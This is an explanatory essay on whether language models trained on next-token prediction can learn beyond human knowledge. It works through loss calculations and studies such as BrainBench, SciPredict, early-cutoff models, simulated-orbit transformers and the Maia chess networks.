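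In a real paper, the main finding usually appears in the abstract and sometimes in the title, so the model has to predict it from very little background. By the results section, the direction of the main effect has already been given, and most of the remaining loss comes from predicting the detailed values.

### The direction of an effect and its size

Suppose a laboratory tests whether a drug helps mice remember the way to a hidden platform in a pool. Ten mice get the drug and ten don't. The laboratory stops any swim that reaches 100 seconds and reports that the treated mice were faster, with an average time of 43.7 seconds.

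A predictor with no information about the drug gives "faster" and "slower" equal probability and loses one bit. One trained on papers about similar drugs might give "faster" 70%. How much this reduces the loss depends partly on the size of the experiment. If the times of individual mice have a standard deviation of 12 seconds, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of 5.4 seconds. If the drug shortens the average time by 5.4 seconds, the treated mice will be faster in 84% of repetitions. The 70% prediction then loses 0.71 bits on average, and a predictor given the drug's exact effect would predict 84% and lose 0.63. With 90 mice in each group, this minimum loss would fall to about 0.015 bits, because chance would almost never reverse the direction of the difference.

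The number is harder to predict. There are 1,000 possible times from 0.0 to 99.9 seconds, so a predictor that assigns them equal probability loses 9.97 bits. If its uncertainty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, measured in units of the last printed digit, its average loss is about log₂(4.13σ) bits, and halving σ reduces the loss by one bit. The average of ten mice has a standard error of 3.8 seconds, or 38 tenths of a second, so even a predictor given the true average for treated mice would lose 7.3 bits. If the laboratory printed a fourth digit, noise would add another 3.3 bits to the loss.

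*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested how well five language models predict measured values, using six datasets released after the models' training data ended. Three of the datasets were experimental. With 100 worked examples in the prompt, the models' errors averaged 14.8% to 21.3% of the measured values, similar to those of the best conventional machine-learning models. For a value near 43.7 seconds, an 18% error is about 8 seconds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 9.9 seconds and a loss of 8.7 bits.

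| What the predictor knows | Average loss on "faster" (bits) | Average loss on "43.7" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the drug or the test | 1.00 | 9.97 |
| What similar studies found | 0.71 | 8.7 |
| The drug's true effect and the true average time | 0.63 | 7.3 |

Perfect knowledge would reduce prediction loss by 0.37 bits on the direction of the result and 2.7 bits on the number. Most tests of language models measure only whether a model can predict a direction or choose among a few outcomes, so they miss most of the reduction a better theory could bring.

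A predictor can also improve without learning anything about mice. If journals mostly print experiments in which the drug worked, the predictor can learn this publication bias and assign a higher probability to "faster". This lowers its average log loss, just as learning about the drug would.

### Picking the real abstract

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, the test closest to what language models are scored on in training. It uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For 200 test cases, neuroscientists changed an abstract's results but kept its background and methods the same, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Human experts saw both versions and picked the one they thought was real. For the language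 models, the researchers computed the average loss per token on each version and counted the version with the lower loss as the model's choice.

The models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and the 171 human experts 63.4%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each item raised the human score to 66.2%. For a calibrated predictor equally confident about every item, the models' accuracy would correspond to 0.31 bits per choice and the experts' to 0.05 bits. Base models did better than versions further trained for conversation. The items that were hard for people were mostly different from those that were hard for models.

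The models might have memorised the abstracts. A memorised text has a much lower loss than you would expect from how well an ordinary program compresses it. Luo and colleagues found this sign in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench. That is weak evidence against memorisation, because scientific articles that certainly were in some models' training data didn't show the sign either. Stronger evidence is that a small model they trained from scratch on published neuroscience papers, without preprints or any BrainBench item, also beat the experts.

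The models used the description of the study. Their accuracy dropped sharply when they saw only the sentences containing the altered result, and also dropped when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same subfield. But an abstract may contain hints that the methods alone would not give. An editor who reverses a finding has to make every later sentence agree with it, including the conclusion. GPT-4 wrote another 100 test cases, and the instructions it was given list edits that contradict the conclusion as a common mistake.

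Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, call BrainBench's task easy because even a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights scores above 80%. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text in reverse order, which process the conclusion before the methods, also did very well on the task. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor has the same loss on a whole abstract in either direction, so comparing whole abstracts measures how well their parts fit together, which is easier than forecasting the result from the methods.

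### Experiments on people

Social scientists often test whether reading a message changes people's opinions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such survey experiments for their working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 to play many different Americans answering the survey, some who had seen the message and some who hadn't, and took the difference between the two groups' answers as its forecast. The forecasts correlated with the real effects at r = 0.85.

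If forecasts and effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the forecasts reduce the bits needed to encode each reported effect by −½ log₂(1 − r²), compared with knowing only the overall distribution of effects. When r is 0.85, the reduction is 0.92 bits. The predictor must get the scale of the effects right to achieve this, and the published version, *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects.

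Memorisation seems unlikely to explain the result, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. Publication bias is also less of a concern, since the researchers had registered their plans before running the experiments. But pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. In a second archive, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, and pooled experts again did about as well as the model. Most people have some idea of how others would react to a message, and a model trained on what people write can learn the same thing. The results show that GPT-4 can predict people well, but they are weak evidence that it has knowledge people lack.

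### Which method will win?

Machine-learning papers usually compare a new method with older ones on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of methods from the same paper and asked models to predict which one won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contained at least one method published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Unmodified models did no better than guessing, even with a tool that searched older papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 with the search tool was right 77% of the time. A version fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before answering was right 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the reasoning it learned from was poor, because the model had written it when its accuracy was near chance.

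For the human comparison, five researchers judged each of 45 pairs about language processing, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the fine-tuned system was right on 29. Choosing the best researcher for each topic after the fact would have given 27, only two fewer than the system.

A new method usually wins in the paper that introduces it, so a model could exploit publication bias by picking whichever method seems newer. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy whether or not the newer method had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods also made little difference. They then had a language model propose other superficial features, such as more complex mathematics, and kept 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. These features helped the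 system but account for only part of its success.

The cleanest test used 33 comparisons from unpublished research projects. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the test supports the larger result only weakly.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applied similar training to models with about 8 billion weights. On comparisons from 2024 or later, the trained models matched or outperformed GPT-5. Before training, they scored 20–30%. An answer counted only if the model gave it in both orders of the two ideas, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

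*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well a model predicts the score of a machine-learning experiment, given its description and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments from the same run. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because running the same training program twice can give different scores. A good forecast can make running an experiment unnecessary, and *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies such forecasts as a way for automated research systems to choose which experiments to run.

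### Physics, biology and chemistry

For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts turned papers published after March 2025 into 405 questions. Each described an experiment and asked for its outcome, as a choice among three or four options, a number or a short explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and specialists in the relevant subfields scored about 20%. Multiple-choice questions made up 40% of the test, so if each has one right option, random guessing on them alone would give 10–13% overall. Some of the models came out late in 2025 and may have been trained on a few of the papers, but that would only have raised their scores.

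The specialists were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, and they were right on about 5% of the questions they rated lowest and about 80% of those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, but it rose with the specialists' ratings. The specialists could therefore tell, to some extent, which results follow from known principles and which depend on facts that only the experiment would reveal.

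BrainBench seems to contradict this, because its models were right more often when they were more confident. But BrainBench measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave the text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked each model to write down a rating. Training with log loss adjusts the probabilities directly, so a model may have useful probabilities without being able to report how sure it is.

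Models also seem to make poor use of the knowledge they already have. Every model tested had more than 70% of the background facts experts had selected for the questions, yet adding the full list of facts to the prompt raised accuracy by about three points. Most models did better with the full list than with only the facts they lacked. When the models generated their own background notes, accuracy usually fell.

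Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026. When the models had to choose which of four technical approaches would succeed, GPT-5.4 was right on 79.2% of the advances made after its training data ended. When they had to say whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, every model scored close to 50%, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

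One of the advances was a finding from December 2025 about two compounds that make opioid receptors in mice release a signalling molecule, GTP, more readily than bind it. The compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. When asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a specific finding was unlikely by then. When it had to give a date, it chose November 2029. Both answers were wrong, but the reasoning was sensible, because the outcome also depends on which experiments people will do and how soon. A paper's methods section already describes the experiments that were done, so near-chance scores on these questions don't show that a model would be equally bad at predicting results from methods.

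### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Test makers mostly guard against memorisation by using papers newer than a model's training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) takes all its tasks from papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for any model in the test. It also excludes 95 candidate papers because earlier preprints existed. It doesn't rely on telling models to ignore what they learned after a certain date, because earlier work had found that models still use that knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with nine models on 470 forecasting questions and found that the instructions don't reproduce genuine forecasting.

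Another check compares a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff. In *InquiTree* (2026), all but one of the models did worse on the newer papers. Wu and colleagues found little difference and concluded that prior exposure can't fully explain a model's performance. *Test of Time* (2025) shows why steady scores are weak evidence that a model has not seen the papers. Scores didn't fall after the cutoff on questions a language model wrote from the papers, but they did fall on questions that left blanks in the original wording of the same papers. A model can apparently remember a sentence and still not recognise the same fact in a new question. Ordinary training scores the model on the original wording, so a low loss on an old results section may come from memory even if the model shows no sign of it when questioned.

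### Training only on the past

Yudkowsky's comment about the list of hashes included a second example that avoids this problem. A model is trained only on scientific papers up to 2010, each preceded by its date and title, and is then prompted with dates and titles from 2020 to generate the papers. Its training data can't contain the answers. In ordinary training, a model may be trained on a 2020 review before the 2012 paper it describes, and then predict the paper's result by recalling the review.

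One commenter noted that earlier papers don't determine everything in later ones, since no earlier paper describes a newly discovered species of bacteria. Another replied that Darwin correctly inferred from an orchid's unusual shape that a moth with a very long proboscis must exist. A predictor that could infer only some such facts would still have a lower loss than one that could infer none. A third commenter doubted that even a superintelligent model would predict later papers well, because nothing in its training would reward it for extrapolating beyond the last date. That is a good reason not to treat failure on this test as a limit on what prediction can teach, though the test would also show how well the model applies its knowledge to a period it never trained on.

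Researchers have since trained real models with early cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys them, including TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. The makers of both wanted forecasting models whose training data could not include text from the period being forecast. Other projects use much earlier cutoffs, from periods with far less text.

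In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its loss on short descriptions of historical events rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The model knew about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War because some later text had slipped through their filters. They mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

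Current models are far too weak to answer that. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights on text from 1700 to 1913, after removing traces of later handling such as library stamps and web addresses. It scored 27.9% on the harder part of a school science test where most questions have four options. A separate project trained a model on text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about experiments that contradict nineteenth-century physics. According to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model scored 0.58 on the project's own physics test. The prompts describe evidence for effects such as radioactive decay, and the model has to explain why the old physics fails. The model is therefore given the results, whereas the thought experiment asks a model to predict them.

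### Better use of the literature, or new knowledge?

Within a single field, the small neuroscience model from the BrainBench study comes closest to the thought experiment. It was trained only on the published literature, and it picked real results over altered ones more often than neuroscientists did. Wen and colleagues' system was trained on past comparisons and then judged new ones better than a panel of researchers. In both cases, a model seems to combine many noisy findings better than an expert with a few minutes per question. Wu and colleagues also let the models search the web for material from before the models' cutoffs. This raised their scores, most of all on whether and when an advance would happen, but they still fell short of the scores with unrestricted search.

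Many papers can jointly imply a fact that none of them states and that is new to every reader, so a predictor can exceed human level on some results by using the existing literature better. The ceiling argument overlooks this. Partial progress also lowers the loss, unlike with the hash. But the evidence doesn't show that models can predict results the literature did not imply. Clear evidence would be a model with an early cutoff giving a high probability to a later result that surprised the whole field, and there seems to be no published example.

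## Case notes, news and planetary positions: records by people who only watched

Many records come from people who had no theory and wrote down what they saw. Scientists who write a results section, by contrast, chose what to test and usually had a theory about how it would turn out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the example of doctors keeping case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. A doctor notes that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. Predicting the fever from the earlier part of the note requires some idea of how the disease develops.

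The newsletter credits the example to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A version of it appears in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* In that version, a hospital patient becomes confused and starts to tremble on the third day, and the report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". A high level of ammonia in the blood, which often comes from liver failure, can cause both symptoms. The doctor copies the laboratory's result, but the model has to predict it.

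In the supplement's example, the model gives 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal" and 10% to other words, and the next word is "normal". The loss is 2.3 bits; it would have been 0.5 if the next word had been "elevated". Training adjusts the weights to raise the score for "normal" and lower the scores for all other words. The push on each score equals the difference between the word's predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the word that appeared, 0 for the rest), so it is 0.8 upwards for "normal" and 0.7 downwards for "elevated".

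One surprising patient doesn't show that the prediction was bad. If 70% of patients with notes like these have high ammonia and 20% have normal levels, a network that already predicts those percentages gets no net push to change them over many notes. The loss can then fall only if the network finds something earlier in the notes that separates the two groups, such as a history of heavy drinking or a new sedative. Finding it amounts to making a diagnosis. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that enough of this training produces a model that makes certain diagnoses better than most doctors. They mention benchmarks that compare models with doctors, but those models have usually had further training, so their scores are weak evidence about prediction alone.

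A doctor's note also depends on the doctor. Someone ordered the ammonia test because they suspected a liver problem. Whoever writes the discharge report already knows the result and may word the earlier parts to fit it. A predictor can therefore lower its loss by learning how doctors write as well as by learning medicine.

### Text as a shadow of its causes

Nardo suggests in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* that we imagine the entire universe as the writer of the internet, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* with a remark he attributes to Sutskever, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever said something similar in the conversation with Jensen Huang where he described the detective novel. The blogger Miessler quotes him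 in *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* as calling text "a projection of the world". Sutskever claimed that a network can compress the statistical patterns in text very well only by learning some representation of the process that produced it.

In a 2024 post on the blog New Savanna, the writer objected that Sutskever had confused the structure of the world with the structure of human thought, which is what text expresses. The objection is strong for an essay but weaker for a temperature chart, because the number on the chart depends on the patient, whatever the nurse believes. What people record still depends on their ideas, though. If nobody measures ammonia, a model trained on the notes can learn about it only through its effects on things that people did record.

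Somebody has often already written down the law that explains a set of observations. The Effective Altruism Forum post *quick thoughts on language models* notes that the web contains accounts of objects dropped on the Moon and on the International Space Station, as well as explanations of Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. A model that predicts falling objects well may therefore have learned the law from those explanations. A test of whether prediction can teach a model more than the writers knew must use a law that none of them stated.

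### How a few trivial notes can fix a rule

Suppose a new disease causes a fever that returns every p days after the first attack, with the same p for every patient. No doctor knows this. Each doctor sees one patient again, on whatever day the patient happens to come back, and writes a one-line note. Before reading any notes, a predictor considers the twelve values of p from 2 to 13 equally likely.

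| Note | Periods that still fit all the notes | Probability the predictor gave to this outcome | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12: fever | 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 5/12 | 1.26 |
| Day 6: no fever | 4, 12 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| Day 8: fever | 4 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| Day 20: fever | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first note alone fits five periods, the second nine and the third three. Only one period fits all three notes. The predictor's total loss is 3.58 bits, which is log₂ 12, the information needed to pick one period out of twelve. It loses nothing on later notes. A predictor that has learned only that these patients have a fever one day in four keeps losing 0.81 bits per note, or about 811 bits over a thousand notes. The records can contain the rule even if no doctor compared them or suspected a pattern.

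Physicians have known since antiquity that malarial fevers return every two or three days, which is enough to predict the next attack without knowing the cause. Nobody saw the parasite in a patient's blood until 1880.

The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s but never found the law behind its motion. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts up to 1601 that has to predict each entry in his journal. About every two years, Mars appears to turn around and move backwards across the sky for some ten weeks. The AI would have a lower loss if it could work out when these reversals happen.

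Johannes Kepler found the pattern in Brahe's records after Brahe's death. One of his methods combined entries to locate Mars, because a single entry gives the planet's direction but not its distance. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit after 687 days, when the Earth is somewhere else in its own orbit. Two entries 687 days apart therefore give lines of sight to that point from two different places, and Mars is where the lines cross.

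Kepler abandoned an earlier theory because it missed some of Brahe's recorded positions by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width, and he trusted those positions to within about two arcminutes. Halving the error on a printed measurement saves one bit, so cutting a predictor's typical error from eight arcminutes to two would save about two bits per entry. A cruder theory would already have saved some bits, so training could reward each improvement along the way, which it can't do with a hash.

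### Inferring a city from its distances

The doctors' notes are separate documents, so a language model would have to combine evidence it saw at different points in training. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models already trained for conversation, on short documents that each contained one fact about something hidden.

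In one task, the documents gave the distance or compass direction between a known city and a place with a code name such as "City 50337". The hidden place was Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York or Lagos. The distance to one known city puts the hidden place somewhere on a circle on the globe. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third is enough to tell which is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added noise so that the models couldn't look up a memorised distance.

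They trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 documents per hidden place. When asked which city "City 50337" was, the models named it correctly 56% of the time on average, with none of the documents in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other options were foods from neighbouring countries, although no training document mentioned food.

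In another task, each document gave a single input and output of an unnamed function. From pairs such as 19 and 6, models could often work out the rule "divide by three and round down" and write it as a line of code. They could also do this when the rule was to add an unusual number such as 883, but they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition.

The coin task was closest to case notes with a lot of random variation. Each document showed flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Predicting 80% when the truth is 70% adds only about 0.04 bits per flip to the loss, compared with 0.88 bits from the coin's own randomness. Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models weren't accurate when asked for the probability, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave more weight to "0.8" than those trained on the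 70% coin. The researchers could use these weights to identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

Putting up to 200 of the documents into the prompt worked less well than training on them, and it essentially failed for the cities and the coins. This suggests that the models worked out the hidden fact during training, rather than by recalling the documents when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), later work found that models can also describe a behaviour they have been trained to show. The paper also reports that models absorb more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data confirm the reliable ones. A predictor reading notes by careful and careless doctors would need to make the same distinction.

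These experiments made the inference easier than it would be in ordinary training. All the documents were about the hidden facts, whereas a few notes on a new disease would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. The models also already knew about Paris and about division by three, so they had to recognise something familiar, but a new disease has no existing name or description to recognise. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially for complicated hidden structure, and think that current models are unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. Their experiments do show that a model can learn and state a fact that none of its new training documents contained.

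### Good predictions of orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the Brahe thought experiment with simulated solar systems. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of a star's planets at regular intervals, and the transformer learned to predict the next position. The researchers turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins.

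The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very well. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

If the network had been calculating positions from gravity, a little further training should have enabled it to report the forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces along the orbits of our own solar system and had it predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and none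 was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and didn't involve distance.

As a check, the researchers applied the same program to the answers of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law all five times. A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so positions alone can't reveal it. The researchers therefore also gave the network two true forces for each test system, which in principle was enough to determine the masses' contribution.

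They also tried three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five systems, each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Anyone who guessed this could have calculated the rest from one of the ten, since within one system the force depends only on distance. Most of the estimates were poor, although the models had been trained on text that states Newton's law. The test was small and newer models have overtaken these, but it shows that having read a law doesn't guarantee recognising when it applies.

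Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure partly to the division into bins. A new network treats neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols and has to learn from examples that they are close together. After training, the best linear prediction of the true coordinates from the network's internal representation explained only 86% of their variation. A circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

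Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on exact coordinates, with random noise added to the earlier positions. Newton's law needs only a planet's current position and velocity, which can be worked out from two successive positions. They therefore varied how many past positions the network received and checked which quantities a simple linear formula could extract from its internal values. The table gives the share of the variation that the formula explained.

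| Past positions the network could see | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit (ellipse) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | higher |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | lower |

When given two planetary positions, the network represented forces, as Newton would have. When given a hundred, it represented the ellipse that fits the past orbit, as Kepler would have, which gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Extracting a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, and the method works only for quantities that researchers think to look for.

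Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is so weak. Every simulated orbit was therefore an ellipse, and Kepler's laws were enough to predict it. Training with log loss doesn't reward a deeper explanation that leaves predictions of the next token unchanged, so it gave no advantage to Newton's law here.

Real records sometimes include a planet's departures from an ellipse. Uranus strayed from its calculated path because an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found that planet, Neptune, within a degree of where Urbain Le Verrier had placed it using Newton's law. Astronomers who only wrote down Uranus's positions had been recording Neptune's effects. A predictor of their records could use Newton's law to remove some of the loss that remains when it predicts from an ellipse alone.

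Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies of models trained on orbits as a sign that current language models can't quite surpass their teachers in this way, though they see no obstacle in principle. But even a network that found only Kepler's ellipses would have found something Brahe didn't know. The simulation is also weaker support for the thought experiment because the network learned from ten million solar systems, while Brahe's journal covered one.

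Whether such a network understands orbits depends on what "understand" means, and Vafa says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that researchers have no consensus on that. It is easier to settle which questions the network can answer. It could predict a planet's next position but not the force acting on the planet.

### Predicting what happens to a patient and choosing a treatment

AGI Friday suggests a network that has built a theory of the new disease could predict which medicine will help. Predicting a medicine's effect takes more than predicting the notes. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, and 200 patients have the following outcomes.

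| | Severe cases | Mild cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the drug | 32 of 80 die | 1 of 20 dies | 33 of 100 die |
| Not given the drug | 10 of 20 die | 8 of 80 die | 18 of 100 die |

The drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. If the notes record how ill each patient was, a predictor can learn this. If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and didn't write it down, the best possible predictor puts the probability of death at 33% after "received the drug" and 18% otherwise. Both numbers are right as predictions of the next line, but anyone who used them to choose a treatment would withhold a drug that works.

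More notes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the drug's effect. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, would, and a model could learn the effect from a report of the trial. It could also learn from other texts that doctors tend to give strong drugs to very sick patients, and so suspect that this had happened in the notes. The problem doesn't arise for diseases that follow their course regardless of what doctors do, or for the orbit of Mars, which Brahe's observations didn't affect.

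### News, where much of the loss is irreducible

Yudkowsky's list of hard texts includes news stories about a particular day, where perhaps no human could have predicted the next event. A commenter on Nardo's post added records of stock prices and thought that reaching zero loss on them would require extremely high capability, but probably no level of capability would be enough. When traders can predict from public information that a price will rise, they buy, and the price rises until the information no longer helps predict it. If a rise and a fall are then equally likely given everything written so far, even the best predictor has one bit of loss on the direction.

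Most news is easier to predict than prices, but extra skill reduces the loss only slightly. Suppose the favourite wins 80% of votes of a certain kind. A predictor that always gives the favourite an 80% chance loses 0.72 bits per vote on average. A better predictor can tell the half of the votes that the favourite wins 95% of the time from the half it wins 65% of the time, and loses 0.61 bits on average. Learning to tell them apart might take years of studying politics, and it reduces the loss by 0.11 bits per vote.

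Readers of a news story also rarely have to make a real forecast, because the headline, like the title of a scientific paper, usually gives the result. The first words of the headline may even help them predict the rest. After "In a surprise move, the central bank", a reader knows that the expected decision is now unlikely. As with scientific papers, a model may also have read about the consequences of a vote before it has to predict the vote.

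People also use language models to make forecasts directly. Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. According to AGI Friday, Scott Alexander announced in 2026 that AI superforecasters had arrived, and said he would concede he was wrong if AI forecasters hadn't far surpassed the best human ones within one to two years. The newsletter's writer struggled to give more than a 15% chance that AI forecasters will soon be vastly better than people.

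Success on Alexander's test would be weak evidence of what prediction alone teaches. An AI forecaster typically searches recent news before it answers, and often writes out its reasoning or averages several attempts. Its developers may also have trained it further on past questions with known outcomes. A base model that reads the start of a news story has only those words and what it learned from data up to its training cutoff. When Wu and colleagues let models look for information about scientific advances, they found that searching matters a great deal for forecasts.

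Further training on forecasting questions with known outcomes rewards a model for giving the event a good probability, whereas ordinary training rewards it for predicting every word of the story, including the reporter's adjectives. A forecaster given this further training may draw on what its base model learned about politics or economics, but its score can't separate that knowledge from what the extra training or the latest news added.

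A fairer test of prediction would use a base model with a known training cutoff and stories published soon after it. Researchers could cut each story off before the first word that reveals the outcome, remove earlier hints such as the word "surprise", and record the probability the model assigns to the actual outcome. They could compare the model's log loss with that of skilled people who had read nothing published after the same cutoff.

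## A weak chess player's next mistake

Chess websites publish records of ordinary players' games, which contain many bad moves. A language model reading a record has to predict each next move, good or bad. Players make mistakes with little effort and usually without noticing. To predict a mistake, the model may have to understand the position better than the player did, although simple rules can predict some common mistakes.

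### Knowing the trap and knowing who falls into it

Suppose a player leaves a pawn undefended as bait. If the opponent's queen takes it, the queen will be trapped three moves later. The opponent has 30 legal moves, and the best is a quiet knight move. Among opponents of a certain strength, 60% take the pawn, 30% play the knight move, and the remaining 10% are split evenly among the other 28 moves.

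| What the predictor knows | Probability it gives the pawn capture | Probability it gives the knight move | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules of chess | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.91 |
| The best move | 0.3% | 90% | 5.77 |
| The best move and the bait | 45% | 45% | 1.85 |
| Also how often these players take the bait | 60% | 30% | 1.78 |

The second predictor, which expects strong play, does worse than one that knows only the rules. Knowing both the bait and the best move saves about three bits. Knowing the exact frequencies saves only another 0.07 bits for these players, but it matters more for masters. If 2% of masters take the pawn and 88% play the knight move, knowing this saves 0.76 bits compared with giving each move 45%.

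In a position that nobody has reached before, the predictor has no record of how many people took the pawn, so it has to estimate from the position how likely the player is to take it. That likelihood depends on how hard the trap is to see. Most weak players will notice if they would lose the queen on the next move, but many won't if the trap takes three moves to close. A predictor that works out the trap can make a better estimate by using something about the position that the player missed.

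In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky describes such a predictor as an actress who plays you and makes the errors she expects you to make, though she may not be prone to them herself. A grandmaster could likewise imitate a beginner by taking the pawn on purpose.

Predicting an error can also take less skill than avoiding it. A child who has not learned to borrow in subtraction may always take the smaller digit from the larger, and so write 35 instead of 25 for 52 − 27. To predict that answer, a predictor needs only the child's faulty rule, which is simpler than correct subtraction, and it could have learned the rule from marked homework.

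Knowing the correct answer helps a predictor when the child sometimes gets it right. Suppose the child follows the faulty rule and writes 35 seven times out of ten, and writes the correct answer, 25, the other three. A predictor that knows only the faulty rule, and spreads the remaining 30% over the other 89 two-digit numbers, has an average loss of 2.8 bits. One that can also subtract has an average loss of 0.9 bits. Similarly, a model can predict many chess mistakes from the rule that weak players grab undefended pawns, without understanding the traps. The question is how much a trained model gains by also understanding them.

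### Models trained to predict human moves

Chess organisations measure a player's strength by an Elo rating, which is calculated from results against other rated players. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them. The chess site Lichess, which publishes its games, uses a rating system derived from Elo. Its average rating in 2020 was 1525.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict human moves on Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating range, with the ranges running from 1100 to 1900. The researchers tested the networks on positions from later games, leaving out openings, which players often memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. They measured how often a network's top prediction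 matched the move the person played.

Maia was compared with Stockfish and Leela, two chess engines built to win, after they were weakened in the usual ways. Stockfish was limited in how many moves ahead it could look, and the versions of Leela came from early in its training against itself. Stockfish matched 33–41% of human moves and Leela at most 46%. Maia's lowest score was 46%, when the network trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of players rated 1100, and its highest was over 52%.

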